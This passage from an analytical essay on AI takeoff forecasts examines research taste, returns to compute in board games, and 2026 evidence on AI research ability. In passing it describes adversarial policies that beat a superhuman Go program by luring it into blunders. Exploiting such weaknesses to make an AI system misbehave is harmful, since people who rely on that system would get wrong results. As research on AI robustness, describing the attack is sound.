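A more serious objection is that the model extrapolates far beyond the human range. It implies that an AI 9.3 standard deviations above the median researcher would get 3.7³, or about 51, times as much value from each experiment. No person has ever been that far above the median, and nobody knows whether experiments can be chosen that well. The team replies that the model's limits on taste make growth slower than exponential in practice, and that the exponential is a good approximation near the human range. In a survey of 12 people, the gain per standard deviation was about the same near the top of the range as across its whole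 upper half. This is weak evidence even about people, and it can't show whether the pattern continues for another six standard deviations.

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that taste could improve on the human level by at least a factor of 1,000. They see no sign that returns diminish among the best researchers. Like Greenblatt, they also doubt that the limit falls exactly where the human range ends. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't establish how much, and Kokotajlo and Lifland describe this part of their reasoning as highly speculative.

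Taste may also depend on experience rather than being a general ability that rises with compute. Researchers develop it by running experiments and seeing what works, and it becomes less reliable as the field moves on to problems unlike the ones they learned from. If the same is true of AI, a shortage of compute for experiments would slow improvement in taste as well as the experiments themselves, and the model has no term for this effect.

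The length of takeoff that a forecaster reports from a given simulation also depends on how far beyond the top researcher an AI must be to count as superintelligent. The threshold used here is twice the gap between the top and median researchers, but nothing in the equations changes at that point. With Lifland's December inputs and the assumptions behind the last table, AI would take 2.7 months to get one gap beyond the top researcher, 6.7 months to get two gaps beyond and about a year to get three.

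The choice matters even more for abilities outside AI research. The model doesn't simulate how AI gets better at law, medicine or persuasion, so the user specifies how many gaps beyond the top AI researcher an AI must be before it also matches the top experts in everything else. AI Futures Project acknowledges that this conversion is very rough. The date for superintelligence therefore depends on a guess about how well skill at AI research transfers to other fields, and simulated takeoff times are sensitive to that guess.

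### How much depends on taste

If taste were fixed at the level of the top human researcher in the calculation behind the table of taste inputs, software would take 37 months to gain 4.6 OOMs, compared with 6.7 months using Lifland's December inputs. It would take longer because nothing would offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. By the end of the period, progress would be 1/28 as fast as at the start, compared with about half as fast when taste improves.

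This calculation somewhat overstates the role of taste because it holds the stock of chips and the rate of experiments constant. In the full model, growth in compute can lead to superintelligence when improvements in taste aren't enough, though usually more slowly. Automated coding also contributes, but less and less as compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use taste to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If a tenth of researchers' time goes on such work, research as it is done today could go at most ten times as fast. They argue that an AI with better taste would choose more valuable experiments, so a company could learn more even if each experiment took as long as before. The argument is sound, but it means that a speed-up of hundreds or thousands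 of times depends on taste far better than any that researchers have measured.

The quality term therefore has little effect on when AI automates coding, but a large effect on how fast AI improves after it surpasses the best researchers. The most useful new evidence would be a public test of how much each generation of AI improves at choosing experiments, with enough difficult problems to keep measuring improvement after AI passes the best human.

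## Does AI that already surpasses people support these extrapolations?

Greenblatt's exchange rate and the AI Futures Model both assume that effective compute keeps adding ability at about the same rate after AI passes the best human. Each order of magnitude adds 1.2 standard deviations under Greenblatt's rate and about 1.35 in the AI Futures Model. Nobody can check this assumption for AI research yet, but AI passed the best players of several board games years ago, and in 2026 it matched or passed skilled people at some kinds of intellectual work.

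### How playing strength grew with computing power

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference, d, between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a 400-point rating lead should score about 91 percent, or odds of ten to one. The scale has no upper limit, so it can rate programs that no person can beat. In 2021 the best chess program, Stockfish, was rated 665 points above the highest rating any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. If the two ratings are comparable, Carlsen at his peak would have scored about 2 percent against it.

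*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) traced chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the computing power they used grew by eight orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase came with roughly the same gain in rating, and Go programs followed a similar pattern. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 systems to play Hex, a game of connecting two sides of a board, and found the same relationship between rating and training compute. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found it again in Connect Four and Pentago.

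A program can also become stronger by searching more possible continuations before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of KataGo, a leading Go program, with different amounts of search. Without search, it played like a weak professional. With 8 simulated continuations per move, it was among the top 500 players in the world, and with 512 it was more than 600 rating points above the best of them.

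| Game | What increased | Elo points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Deep Blue team's estimate | Speed of one chess machine | 200 |
| Chess, 1957 to 2019 | Computing power used by programs | 242 |
| Go | Computing power used by programs | 246 |
| Hex | Training compute | 500, until perfect play |
| Go, KataGo from 8 to 512 continuations | Search per move | About 800 |

Training compute and search compute can partly replace each other. In Hex, a system with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

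The chess figures allow a rough comparison with Greenblatt's forecast. At 200 to 242 points per order of magnitude, six orders of magnitude would add 1,200 to 1,450 points. This is close to the distance from an average player, rated about 1,500, to Carlsen. Greenblatt's 7.2 standard deviations are about 1.4 times the distance from the median to the best person in a profession of 2 million. The two gains are similar in size, although the chess figures suggest a somewhat slower rate.

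The true rate for chess may be even lower, because these figures count only physical computing power, and the programs' algorithms were also improving. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer could have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Effective compute therefore grew faster than physical compute, and each order of magnitude of it added fewer points than the historical trend implies. In Go, by contrast, the figures for search and for AlphaGo's training are several times higher than the historical figure. The rate depends heavily on what researchers count, even within a single game.

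### Did gains slow down above the best players?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, estimated how long programs took to go from beginner to better than any human at chess, Go and English draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020; Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020; AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020).

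| Game | Time from beginner to superhuman | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 38 years, to 1994 | Perfect play after 13 years |
| Chess | About 49 years, to 2006 | 656 more Elo points by 2020 |
| Go | More than 30 years, to 2017 | A new version won 89 of 100 games against the old one within months |

Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year while crossing the human range and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. Early ratings are unreliable, so the difference means little, but there is no sign of a slowdown. In Go, a score of 89 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 360 points, which DeepMind gained between May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, and October of that year.

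Draughts programs stopped improving once they played perfectly. Jones's Hex systems improved steadily until they were close to perfect play, then levelled off when they reached it. Harder games left more room for improvement. Each one-step increase in board size added about 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play, and perfect play then took seven times as much compute.

The human level is not a special point on these curves, and the computing power needed to reach it varies widely between fields. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov at chess.

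### Why games may be a poor guide

A program can play millions of games against itself, and every game ends with an exact result. Its opponent is always equally strong, so it never runs out of useful practice. It also has a perfect simulation of the game, whereas an AI that designs drugs or training methods must often wait for an experiment.

Competition also turns small advantages into large differences in rating. Jones compares Hex to a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. Suppose the numbers lie between 0 and 1. A player who draws 1,000 numbers can expect a best of about 0.999, and one who draws a million can expect about 0.999999. The second player's best number is only about 0.1 percent higher, but it wins 999 games in 1,000, a lead of 1,200 Elo points. Someone paying for the number rather than the win would gain almost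 nothing from the extra compute. Elo can therefore rise steadily while the quality of the work hardly improves.

Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. KataGo's results violate this assumption. The researchers who estimated its rating also trained opponents that beat KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into blunders rather than by playing well in general. A system far above the best human on average can still have weaknesses that a much worse player can exploit.

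Thompson and colleagues also found steady gains in three practical fields. Each tenfold increase in computing power improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree and raised the accuracy of predicted protein shapes by 6.7 points out of 100. For the oil company BP, it raised the share of successful wells by 43 percentage points, while the remaining oil became harder to find each year. But all three measures have a limit. BP's rate could not continue for even three tenfold increases, because the share of successful wells cannot exceed 100 percent.

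### What AI did in 2026

METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the work that takeoff models describe. In it, public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This shows ability at or above the level of a good professional, but not ability beyond that of any human, because the people tested were not the best in the world and had limited time.

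Another METR study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured speed. In its pilot experiment, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is useful evidence about how much faster research might go, but people could also reach the same result with the older model, with more time.

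Models did worse on tasks that could not be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But designing a good evaluation takes much the same judgement as research taste, which the fastest forecasts depend on. The preliminary finding that Claude Opus 5 matched experts at research taste came from tasks with checkable answers.

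Mathematics provides the clearest cases of AI doing what no person had done. Genewein and colleagues list several, including a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

These results go beyond what any person had achieved, but we can't tell from them how much came from better ideas and how much from faster or more extensive work. Volume is part of AI's advantage, since OpenAI used AI to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Genewein and colleagues describe work at this level as possible today only at steep expense, so the results aren't evidence of low cost.

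Other evidence concerns only cost. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on reasoning, mathematics and science tests has fallen by a factor of 13 a year. A company can therefore buy far more of the same work for its money, but the estimate doesn't show whether AI can do harder work.

### Which measures can continue past human level?

METR's time horizon can't measure AI on problems that no person could solve, and it may become impractical well before AI reaches those problems. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in under two years and a 40-year career in about three and a half, but METR could not time anyone on a task that long.

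This difficulty already affects the data. METR estimates human times for tasks that none of its testers completed. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible error in human times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. Uncertainty also grows as models complete nearly all the tasks. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

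Equal percentage increases in an AI's time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

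Horizons measured on tests may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work, and that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with internal data from two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

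The Epoch Capabilities Index rates models without using the time people take to do tasks. It treats benchmarks somewhat as Elo treats opponents. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and a model's expected score on it follows an S-shaped curve as the model's ability rises. The index can therefore measure ability beyond that of the best human, as long as testers can write problems that the best models fail and can recognise a correct answer.

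*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. It also explains why the same progress looks different on a benchmark with a maximum score. It estimates that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A millionfold increase in compute would then cut errors to about an eighth, for example from 8 percent to 1 percent. How much this matters depends on the use. An engineer who checks short pieces of code would notice little difference between 92 and 99 percent accuracy, but one who wants AI to complete a long chain of steps without help would benefit greatly, because a single error can ruin the whole chain.

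Few sources directly estimate how many index points correspond to an order of magnitude of effective compute, but two growth rates give a rough figure. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If effective compute grew 10- to 15-fold a year, each order of magnitude corresponded to 12 to 14 points, and six would correspond to 70 to 85.

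These points have no fixed economic value. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point had recently raised productivity in AI research by about 9 percent. At that rate, an order of magnitude would make research 2.8 to 3.3 times as productive, between Davidson's two figures of 2.2 and 4. This agreement gives his figures some support, but only weak support, because the 9 percent estimate covers a period when people still choose what to work on.

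### Steady returns, but not everywhere

The evidence suggests that returns to compute depend on the domain. Within a domain, each order of magnitude of compute usually adds a similar amount until performance approaches a ceiling, and this trend doesn't visibly change when AI passes the best human. Returns to raw compute therefore diminish steeply, which the extrapolations already account for by measuring compute in orders of magnitude. But results from games don't establish the rate of improvement or the ceiling for AI research.

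Recent data from AI companies don't point to a general slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine this finding properly. The finding also concerns the speed of progress while people are still involved, not how much ability each order of magnitude adds beyond human level.

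Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress on several measures, but cautions that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. This matters for Greenblatt's forecast because it adds the same 7.2 standard deviations to AI research as to every other research field. A gain of that size is plausible for proofs, code and other work that a computer can check, if the ceiling on performance is high enough. The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show AI reliably matching the best people at choosing research directions, so it can't show how quickly AI would improve after passing them.
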